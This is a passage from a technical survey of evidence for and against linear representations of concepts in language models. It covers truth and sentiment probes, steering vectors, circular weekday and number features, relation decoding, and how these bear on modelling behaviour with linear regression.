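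Marks and Tegmark also found that good probes can be poor steering vectors. They shifted the activations of false statements along a probe's direction and scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones). In the 13-billion-weight model, they compared two probes trained on statements about cities and their negations. The two were about equally accurate as classifiers, but the direction found by logistic regression scored 0.33, while the difference between the average true and average false activation scored 0.85. The earlier example of "cat" and "happy" shows why this can happen. Logistic regression tilts its vector away from other features that would interfere with classification, while the difference of averages estimates what truth adds to the activation.

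However, a strong steering effect does not prove that a direction represents truth. The direction computed from probable and improbable text scored 0.70 in the same test, even though it was useless as a truth probe on many datasets. This may be because true translations are usually also probable.

Place and date are harder cases because they vary continuously. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran tens of thousands of names of places, people and works through Llama-2 and fitted ridge regressions to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activations. They compared these linear probes with non-linear ones, then repeated the test on whole countries, states, centuries or decades left out of the probe's training data. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that a probe predicts. The error for a name is the share of other names whose predictions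 are closer to its true place or date than its own prediction is, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Llama-2, 70 billion weights | R², linear | R², non-linear | Error, linear | Error, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
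| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The non-linear probes did almost no better than the linear ones, which is good evidence that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information they hold about place and date. The last column tests another possible explanation. If the model had only a separate feature for each country, a probe could add up those features, weighted by each country's latitude, and appear to have found a map. Such a probe should fail on a country it had never seen. The error for places in the world more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5, and Gurnee and Tegmark report that the probes put unseen countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. The error for dates hardly changed. The case for a date direction is therefore stronger than the case for latitude and longitude,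 where features for larger regions could still explain part of the result. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, a 2026 reanalysis of the same data, finds that several different functions of the release year can be read linearly from Llama-2, which suggests that a single date direction is an incomplete description.

### Results on newer models

Recent studies of sentiment and truth still find shared directions, and they measure more precisely how much those directions leave out. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write 3,536 short texts about 221 events. Each event had a good and a bad outcome, told in four tones and for four kinds of reader. They computed a sentiment direction by averaging the difference between the good and bad versions over the training events, then compared it with the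 average differences for new events. The median cosine similarity was between 0.953 and 0.975 across Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

For a single pair of texts, however, the sentiment direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference. The two findings are compatible because the sentiment direction is an average, and averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to one event or one choice of words. Some of the remainder was systematic, since Du and colleagues could predict the tone or the intended reader from it better than they could with shuffled labels. When they steered Llama along the tone components, judges who did not know which text was which preferred the steered output for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of outputs kept the requested sentiment. A supporter of directions can fairly say that part of what the sentiment direction missed was other directions.

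Recent work similarly describes truth as represented linearly, but by several directions where the 2023 work suggested one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and on several kinds of lying. Linear probes transferred well between most of these domains but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on lies that invert expectations. The cosine between two probes, adjusted for how widely the activations spread in each direction, predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's domain (R² = 0.98). The paper concludes that models contain some general truth directions and others that apply to only one or a few domains.

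These studies all start from a concept that a researcher chose, so they provide limited evidence about *most* concepts. *From Stories to Features* (2026) covers a broader set, extracting vectors for 1,036 concepts from pairs of stories, one built around the concept and the other around its opposite, but these are still concepts that people have names for. The paper also lists refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, among the concepts for which earlier researchers found linear structure.

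### Features found without labels

Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this selection because they find directions without anyone naming a concept first. Researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way in a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The same team found features for code that performs addition, security vulnerabilities, gender bias, sycophancy and deception, as Lee and colleagues recount. Much smaller models also have interpretable features, such as one in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model that responded to words beginning with "w".

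The steering result described earlier is the evidence that the model uses the bridge feature. But an autoencoder does not always find the best direction for a concept. *From Stories to Features* cites a benchmark on which simple differences of averages, computed from labelled texts, could outperform autoencoder features at detecting concepts and steering.

### Moving steering vectors between models

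If concepts are directions in two models trained on similar text, an affine map might convert one model's activations into the other's. A steering vector from one model should then work in the other once mapped. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, tested this on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They ran ten million tokens of text through both models and fitted an affine map from the small model's 2,304 dimensions to the large model's 3,584, pairing layers at similar relative depths. They then computed steering vectors in the small model, mapped them and added the results to the large model's activations.

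The transferred vectors could steer the large model, for example by making it write about dogs. Bello and colleagues also measured how far steering moved the model from one answer to the other on a set of multiple-choice tasks. On most tasks, the effects of the transferred vectors correlated highly with those of vectors computed in the large model itself, although steering can be unreliable from one prompt to the next even within a single model. The map had been fitted on general text with no reference to the concepts, so the vectors' success suggests that the two models arrange many concepts in linearly related ways. Marconato and colleagues' theorem implies something like this for the last layers of models with identical predictions, but these were earlier layers of two Gemma models of different sizes, whose predictions differ.

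Another piece of evidence in the paper is weaker than it looks. Bello and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 16,384 autoencoder features of the large model to those of the small one. The map left an error with a total length of about 114, which they call small because random matrices gave much larger errors. But if every feature vector has length 1, as is usual in sparse autoencoders, the small model's features have a total length of √16,384 = 128. A map with 3,584 free dimensions would then leave an error of about 113 even if the two sets of features were unrelated. The random matrices may have given larger errors only because their entries were larger. The case for transfer therefore depends on the steering experiments. These covered one family of models with a shared tokenizer, and Bello and colleagues note that another group, working at the same time, had mixed or negative results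 with affine maps.

### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They imagine a simplified language in which yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female, determine each word. A context settles only some of these concepts. "The ruler of a kingdom is a", for instance, settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is female. The probability of the next word depends only on the concepts that the context has settled. As in a real model, the prediction is softmax(h·u), and training minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct word.

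The first part of the explanation concerns contexts that leave gender open. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are h·(u_queen − u_king), and those of "woman" over "man" are h·(u_woman − u_man). If gender is independent of every other concept and the model has learned the right probabilities, these log-odds are equal to the same constant in every such context. Subtracting one from the other gives

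h·[(u_queen − u_king) − (u_woman − u_man)] = 0.

The two offsets can therefore differ only in directions that none of these contexts use. This argument resembles the older explanation of word-vector analogies and needs a similarly strong assumption. Real concepts are rarely independent, as the earlier example of playing cards suggests.

The second part drops that assumption and turns to contexts that settle the gender. In such a context, every word of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero. Softmax can never output exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further apart. Let f₁ be the activation for a context that requires a female word, f₀ the activation for one that requires a male word, and Δ the offset from the male to the female word of a pair. The part of the loss that Jiang and colleagues study is

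exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀).

If f₁ = (1, 1), f₀ = (−1, 1) and Δ = (a, b), the loss is exp(−a − b) + exp(−a + b). A larger a always lowers it, so gradient descent increases a without limit. For any a, the loss is lowest at b = 0, so gradient descent shrinks b towards zero. One word pair might start with the offset (0.2, 0.9) and another with (0.5, −0.7), but both end up pointing along (1, 0). The same two contexts apply to every pair of words that differ in gender, so all their offsets converge to the same direction.

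Jiang and colleagues prove this for any two different context vectors that stay fixed during training. If training also adjusts the context vectors, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the step from f₀ to f₁ lines up with the word offsets too. In simulations with three to seven concepts linked at random, the average cosine between offsets for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.997. Reasonably linear representations also appeared when there were fewer dimensions than concepts. In LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with the matching word offsets than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

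The theorems explain why directions can arise even if nothing in the architecture favours a particular concept. But they leave out most of the network. In the simplified language, each context has its own freely adjustable vector, whereas a real model must compute that vector from the text through many layers.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) explains how a network could compute a direction that represents truth. The explanation starts from the observation that false statements cluster. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one false statement can therefore better predict the next statement.

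Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of two facts, such as a country with its capital followed by a person with a nationality, where the answers were either both correct or both random. The network first memorised the correct answers, then more slowly developed weights that subtract the answer in the text from the expected one. When the answer is correct, the two largely cancel, so the activation is shorter than when the answer is wrong. Rescaling every activation to a standard size then turns this difference in length into a difference in direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, with weights of this form, a linear probe can separate true from false only after the rescaling. The same rescaling makes the network more confident about the second fact when the first is true. "True" here means only "most frequent in the training data", so the result does not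 show that a model distinguishes facts from popular errors.

### Why directions tolerate interference

A more general argument is that concepts stored as directions are easy for later layers to use. Each neuron in a feed-forward network first computes a weighted sum of the activation. That sum is enough to extract a concept that an earlier layer stored as a direction, and different neurons can extract different combinations of concepts. A concept stored in some other format would need extra computation first. Nanda and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the linear code in Othello, but don't claim it is a complete explanation.

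The cross-talk that comes with superposition is usually small, because the disturbances partly cancel. Two random directions in d dimensions have an inner product of random sign and size about 1/√d, so k other concepts at full strength typically change a reading by about √(k/d). In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 20 other active concepts, that is 0.07. Without cross-talk, a concept's reading is 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 will very rarely confuse the two. Even with 100 other concepts, the typical disturbance is 0.16.

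This is much less strict than Garg and colleagues' formula, which covers even the worst possible combination of concepts. A language model trained on average loss can fail on rare combinations because those failures add little to the average. Tigges and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this. Along the sentiment direction, only the extreme values belonged to clearly positive or negative words, while neutral words filled a wide band in the middle. They took this as a sign of superposition.

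The calculation shows that directions would work well, but not that training finds them. Lee and colleagues describe the idea that networks tend to use information they can retrieve with little computation as largely speculative. Other codes can also hold more concepts, as the results on compressed sensing showed, if the network has enough computation for the search needed to read them.

### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

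Jiang and colleagues' theorems concern the final activation, just before the softmax, but the best experimental results mostly come from earlier layers. In Tigges and colleagues' experiments, sentiment directions found in template reviews transferred best to real reviews in layers near the middle of the model. Gurnee and Tegmark found that place and date became more readable up to about the halfway point and then levelled off. Marks and Tegmark worked at layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. It tested ten depths in Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3, and a layer at 44% of the depth came within 0.004 of the best average probe score, where 1 is perfect. Lee and colleagues report that published examples of non-linear representations come most often from the last layer, where Jiang and colleagues' theory predicts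 linear ones.

The objection is correct that the theorems do not explain these findings, but the theory and the experiments are mostly about different concepts. The theorems apply to concepts that distinguish one possible next word from another, such as the gender of "king" and "queen". The probes test for properties of the text so far that may have little to do with the next word, such as the latitude of a city or the truth of a sentence. Lombardo and colleagues found that the last fifth of the layers mainly converts the leading candidate into a form the unembedding can use. It would not be surprising if properties of the earlier text became harder to read in those layers, or if the representations of numbers took whatever shape helps produce the next digit.

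The argument from weighted sums holds up better, because it applies at every layer. Attention heads and feed-forward networks all start by multiplying the activation by a matrix, so the reason for storing concepts as directions is the same in a middle layer as in the last one. Attention also uses a softmax, so the log-ratio of the attention that a head gives to two earlier positions is linear in the head's query vector, just as the log-odds of two words are linear in the final activation. Jiang and colleagues' proofs do not cover this case, and showing that gradient descent has a similar effect there would take further work. The model of Ravfogel and colleagues is closer to what the probes measure, since its truth direction appears at the end of the first fact and improves the prediction of the second. But it has only one layer, so it cannot be used to predict the depth at which such a direction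 should be clearest.

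## The case that linear structure is only part of the picture

A line suits sentiment and truth well because each has two poles. The case against single directions rests mainly on concepts with a different structure. Weekdays repeat, numbers have both a size and a last digit, and the words in a sentence come in a particular order. Critics accept the results on sentiment and truth, but they argue that people who search with linear tools will mostly find lines, and that people who look for other shapes find those too. Such examples refute the strong version of the hypothesis, but it is harder to determine how much the other shapes matter.

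### Weekdays on a circle

Place the days of the week on a circle of radius 1, with Monday as day 0 and day d at the angle 2πd/7. Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on round to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). "Two days later" is a rotation by 4π/7, about 103 degrees, which sends the point (x, y) to

(−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y).

Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), goes to (1, 0) up to rounding, which is Monday.

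No single direction can represent the weekly cycle. A reading along the first axis gives 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for both Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. Tilting the axis can separate the seven days, but the reading still rises for part of the week and falls for the rest, so it doesn't follow the order of the days. Steering with a fixed vector fails too. If adding v always moved the activation h two days ahead, adding it seven times would move h fourteen days ahead, back to the day it started from. Then h + 7v would have to equal h, so v would have to be zero.

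In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse autoencoder vectors that pointed in similar directions, because a sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many overlapping vectors. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked for irreducible features, meaning those that no rotation divides into two statistically independent parts or two parts that never occur together. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30 for irreducibility, and the days, months and years each appeared in order around a circle.

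Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. The researchers then took the activation at the word "Monday", moved its point on the circle to another day's point, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the correct one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

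GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, so the circles alone are evidently not enough to do the arithmetic.

### Numbers on circles and spirals

A model can also get month arithmetic right without rotating a circle of months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months as a circle at the word "August". At the end of the question, where it computes the answer, it combines the two inputs at layer 18 by adding 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. A circle of months becomes readable at that position only between layers 22 and 25, after the addition.

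The evidence comes from copying part of an activation from one prompt into another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it answers month questions normally. Copying in the other direction, from the August question into an unrelated addition, never produced a month. It produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where the model mistakenly added 100 and gave 114.

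A circle therefore makes rotation by 4π/7 possible, but Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. This doesn't contradict the intervention by Engels and colleagues, because later layers can still get the month in the question from the circle, even if they then convert it to a number.

It doesn't bring back single directions either, because the numbers are on circles too. Feucht and colleagues could read the sum n from the activations as pairs of coordinates,

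cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T),

for the periods T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, so 14 and 24 share a point on it, and period 2 separates odd from even. Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the feed-forward neurons at layer 18, do most of that layer's work on these sums, and they fall into groups by period. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Moving the circles to a different sum also changed the model's answers about weekdays, months and hours, but only after the researchers had enlarged the circles tenfold, so other parts of the activation probably carry some of the same information.

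According to Lee and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark had already described the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Lee and colleagues also list a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. A simple spiral combines a circle with a line. For example, the point (cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), n/10) circles once every ten numbers while rising steadily, so numbers with the same last digit lie directly above one another. The vertical axis is an ordinary linear direction for the size of the number. A researcher who trained a linear probe for size would get an excellent score and could easily miss the circle.

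### Layers like an onion

A linear probe can still pick out each day when the days lie on a circle. Along Monday's direction, Monday's value is 1 and its neighbours' values are 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. Some other shapes can't be separated this way. Lee and colleagues cite 2024 work by Csordás and co-authors on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single vector as they go. These networks encode a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion.

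Suppose one position corresponds to a ring of radius 1 and another to a ring of radius 2 with the same centre. Every point on the inner ring is a weighted average of points on the outer ring. If a linear reading exceeds some threshold everywhere on the outer ring, it must also exceed it on the inner ring, so no linear probe can tell the two apart. A non-linear probe can do so by measuring the distance from the centre.

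This is the clearest kind of counterexample, but it comes from recurrent networks, not transformers. Transformers rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so the overall length of a vector is a poor place to keep information. The results from recurrent networks don't show whether large language models use onion-like codes in some smaller part of the activation.

### Steering along a curve

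If a concept lies on a curve, a straight path between two of its values will leave the curve. On the weekday circle, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is about 0.22 from the centre, while every actual day is 1 away. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in Llama 3.1 8B. In this literature, a manifold is a smooth curve or surface on which a concept's values lie.

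They used simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. The table shows how much the model's output probabilities differed from those it gives without steering. Lower is better, and 0 would mean no difference.

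| Questions about | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

The method guarantees part of this result. The curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday must pass through both. In a second, more convincing experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues started with the desired sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The path they found for weekdays matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the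 curve and 0.24 for the line.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that the weekday curve is continuous. Layer 28 is close to the output, so a gradual change there leads almost directly to a gradual change in the probabilities. When they steered the same model along the circle at layer 2, the later layers turned the smooth movement into steps. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between.

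Gupta and colleagues also tested whether positions between two days on the circle represent anything. They looked at time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday. They found the same kind of shift, but explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Time of day had a more or less ordinary direction of its own, outside the circle, which could be computed from "late" and "early". In sentences about when a train leaves, moving the activation along this direction changed the predicted hour by between one and two hours, while moving it the same distance around the circle, halfway to the next day, changed it by less than 0.02 hours.

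Uncertainty about the day did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved along the line from one day to the centre of the circle, not round the circle towards the other day. In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered, mostly because the surrounding words shifted all seven days together. Once that shift was removed, the activations formed seven clusters.

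These findings are evidence against a continuous ring, but the seven clusters still need two dimensions to form a circle. They may also be weak evidence about concepts that are continuous. A model rarely needs to represent anything between Monday and Tuesday, and Gupta and colleagues leave concepts such as colour for later work.

### Facts that a linear map recovers

Linearity can also fail for relations, such as the one that links a musician to an instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a single affine map per relation could stand in for most of the network. If s is the activation at the name "Miles Davis" in some middle layer and o is the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet", the question is whether

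o ≈ βWs + b

holds with the same W and b for every musician. To estimate W, they measured how small changes in s alter o and averaged the results over eight examples. The constant β corrects for the fact that this method underestimates the size of the change.

They tried 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and counted only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the full model's answer for most subjects. In one of the worst cases, GPT-J named the right chief executive for 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of those answers.

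Even when a linear map captures a relation, there may be no single vector that one can add to the subject to get the answer, as there is in the word analogies. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced the matrix with a fixed offset, o = s + b, the match became much worse. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that for relations such as those between word forms, one can instead drop b and keep the matrix with little loss.

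Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the map did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and they suggested that these sets of answers may be too large for a linear code at one layer. They did not test how often the facts occurred in the training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared together in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. They scored each relation by using the map to edit the subject's activation and recording how often the model's answer changed to the intended one, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar".

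The score rose with the average number of times that a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together (r = 0.82), more closely than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Above a certain average count, the edits worked more than 90% of the time:

- about 1,000 joint appearances in OLMo-7B
- about 2,000 in GPT-J
- about 4,000 in OLMo-1B

Merullo and colleagues repeated the test on the OLMo models at eight points during training, and the threshold held both early and late. Linearity depended on how often the facts had appeared in the training data so far, regardless of the stage of training. Some relations below the threshold were also linear, so a high count makes a linear map likely but isn't required.

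Frequency may not be the cause, though. Models also recall frequent facts better, and in the final OLMo models the score for edits and recall accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points on average. Perhaps exposure helps the model learn the fact, and linearity comes with having learned it. The exceptions suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the edits worked only 44% of the time. Those stars and constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. The chief executives in GPT-J are a similar case, since Hernandez and colleagues tested only those the model knew.

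The size of the answer set looks like the weaker explanation. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that a one-layer transformer can store each subject as a combination of the vectors for its attributes, using a number of dimensions that grows only logarithmically with the number of possible answers. Small networks they trained on artificial facts learned roughly this arrangement. The proof shows that a linear code can accommodate very many answers, but a large model trained on ordinary text may store a fact differently if it has seen it only twenty times.

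If the thresholds hold up, the share of facts that a linear map can recover depends on the training data as much as on the architecture. It could also grow with model size, since OLMo-7B needed a quarter of the exposure that OLMo-1B did, but three models are too few to be sure.

### Accounts that keep part of the linear idea

Two proposals from 2026 treat directions as raw material for something more structured. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, keeps directions for attributes, such as "can fly" or "has feathers", but describes a concept such as "bird" as a region. An activation h is in the region if it passes a threshold for every attribute of a bird:

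h·d₁ ≥ τ₁, h·d₂ ≥ τ₂, and so on.

Each condition is met in one half of the space, and the concept is the region where all these halves overlap. "Eagle" has all the conditions for "bird" plus others, such as "can hunt", so its region lies inside the region for "bird". This explains how a specific concept can be contained in a more general one, which is hard to express with one direction per concept.

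A single linear probe usually can't identify a concept that requires two attributes to each exceed a threshold. If the attributes are the two axes of a plane and both thresholds are 0, the concept is the upper right quarter. The point (0.1, 0.1) belongs to it, but (5, −1), (−1, 5) and (−1, −1) do not. No straight line can separate the first point from the other three, because that point lies inside the triangle they form.

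Xiong proves that thresholds on attributes always produce a lattice, an ordering of concepts in which any two have a most general concept below them and a most specific one above. Any table of objects and yes-or-no attributes produces such a lattice, even one filled in at random, so the hypothesis depends on whether the thresholds sort real objects correctly. Xiong tested this on animals, plants, food, events and cognition, using categories from the dictionary database WordNet and attributes supplied by GPT-4o, and reports that the models' vectors encode the hierarchies.

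The other proposal deals with word order. If an activation were just the sum of vectors for "actor", "chef" and "see", then "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would have the same activation. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* proposes that models first combine each word (the filler) with its place in the sentence (the role), multiplying every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector, and then add the results.

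Let "actor" be (1, 0) and "chef" (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Multiplying each entry of a word's vector by each entry of its role's vector gives (1, 0, 0, 0) for "actor" as subject and (0, 0, 0, 1) for "chef" as object, which add up to (1, 0, 0, 1). Swapping the two words gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The first and third entries always match the subject's vector, (1, 0) for "actor" and (0, 1) for "chef". Reading off those entries is a linear operation, so linear probes work on this code even though it is built by multiplication.

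When fitted to sentences of this form, the filler-role formula explained over 60% of the variation in the activations of Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and over 90% in models designed to produce vectors for whole texts. This is good evidence that models add up contributions from words in particular roles, but weaker evidence for the multiplication. A formula that gave "actor as subject" and "actor as object" two unrelated vectors would fit the same data at least as well, because the filler-role formula is a special case of it. The multiplication would have stronger support if the filler-role formula could predict the activation for a word in a role that the word never had in the fitted data.

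### A circle lies in a plane

A defender of the linear hypothesis can answer much of this by pointing out that a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is a linear subspace. The probe that Engels and colleagues used is itself linear, since each of the two coordinates, cos(2πd/7) and sin(2πd/7), is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Engels and colleagues agree. They call their circles linear in the sense that they occupy a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. Their revised hypothesis is

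h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each f is now a short list of numbers in place of a single number, and each V is a matrix that places the list in activation space.

Much of the linear account still holds when a model represents a concept, such as the day of the week, in a plane rather than along a single direction. Activations are still sums of separate contributions, and nearly perpendicular planes can share a space in superposition much as nearly perpendicular directions can. Linear probes still find the information if researchers train them to predict the right coordinates. Researchers can also change the day by replacing only the part of the activation that lies in the plane.

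A circular representation, such as one for the days of the week, doesn't fit the idea that each concept has one direction, which many methods rely on. No fixed vector moves every day to the one two days later, and the cosine between "the weekday direction" and another direction is undefined. Individual autoencoder features also become harder to trust as units, because an autoencoder splits a circle into several overlapping features, and someone who labels them one at a time may never notice that they form a cycle.

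The reply also needs a limit on the number of dimensions. Any seven activations lie in a flat space of at most six dimensions, whatever shape they form, so finding that they lie in a subspace is barely informative unless the subspace is small. That assumption also matters for the argument from linear representations to linear models. Two dimensions for seven weekdays is a real finding, but the sums in Llama 3.1 8B already take eleven coordinates, two for each period except 2, which needs one. The reply doesn't help with the onion-like codes, because two concentric rings also lie in a plane and a linear probe in that plane still can't separate them.

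## The argument from linear representations to linear models

Few researchers write out how they get from "the model stores concepts as directions" to "linear regression can stand in for the model". A fair reconstruction has four steps:

1. The concepts that matter for some behaviour are linear in a feature map φ(x), such as the activations at one layer.
2. The behaviour depends on those concepts roughly linearly.
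3. A linear readout of φ is kernel regression with the kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), however complicated φ is.
4. So results about kernel regression carry over to the behaviour.

Evidence for linear representations is relevant mainly to step 1. Step 2, that behaviour depends linearly on concepts, depends on what the model does with its activations. Step 3 is algebra and would hold even if no concept were represented by a direction. Step 4, that regression results carry over, depends mainly on how the model learns.

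### Linear concepts and non-linear behaviour

Step 1 is stronger than the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, because it covers every concept that matters for the behaviour, all in the same φ. A sentiment direction is little help in modelling how a language model summarises a film if the model stores the plot in some other form. Circular concepts such as weekdays are less of a problem, since φ can include both coordinates of the circle.

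Even if every relevant concept has a direction, the behaviour may combine them non-linearly. In the Othello model, for example, whose disc it is (s) and whose turn it is (t) have separate directions, and the disc's colour is their product, s × t. A model that had to name the colour would therefore satisfy step 1 but fail step 2. Adding s × t to the feature map would fix the argument only if the activations at that layer already contain the product.

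Some steering results do support step 2. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. They added a persona vector to the activations at strength m and put N example answers in the prompt. If the concept is linear and other concepts barely interfere, the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona should be

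a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. With a = 2 and log-odds of −3 before steering, for instance, strengths of 0, 1 and 2 give log-odds of −3, −1 and 1, or probabilities of about 5%, 27% and 73%. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over five personas.

The fit holds only within limits. For two of the personas, Bigelow and colleagues restricted the strength to between −1.5 and 1.5, because stronger steering no longer had a steady effect. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers. An experiment that varies only one concept can easily miss an interaction between two, because the product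 s × t rises in a straight line with s if t stays at 1.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for a simplified model with no layers between the steered vector and the logits. In that case the rule follows directly from the softmax formula, so using this model means assuming step 2.

In real models, how well steering works depends on the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested whether a concept's direction, when multiplied by the unembedding, favours the tokens that steering is supposed to produce. The ranking of concepts by this measure correlated with their steerability at 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. By contrast, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between steering success and the distance between the activations for positive and negative examples. A large distance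 usually makes a concept easier to read, so the lack of a relationship with steering success is a good reason to treat steps 1 and 2 as separate claims.

### A linear structure in the outputs

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) reached something like step 2 without looking at activations. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, they built large tables with a row for each prompt, a column for each possible response, and the model's logits as entries. The tables had low approximate rank, so weighted sums of a modest number of rows can roughly reproduce all the others. They could even generate a response to one prompt from a weighted sum of the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

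Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes from MIT, turn this finding into an explicit premise. For an instruction s, a prompt p and a response r, they assume that

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s)·ψ(p, r),

with vectors of about 10,000 entries. They point out that this is a stronger claim than the usual one about individual concepts in activation space, since it covers whole responses. It is also a claim about different vectors. A low-rank table guarantees that some φ and ψ exist, but they need not be the activations at any layer.

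### Why any linear readout is a kernel regression

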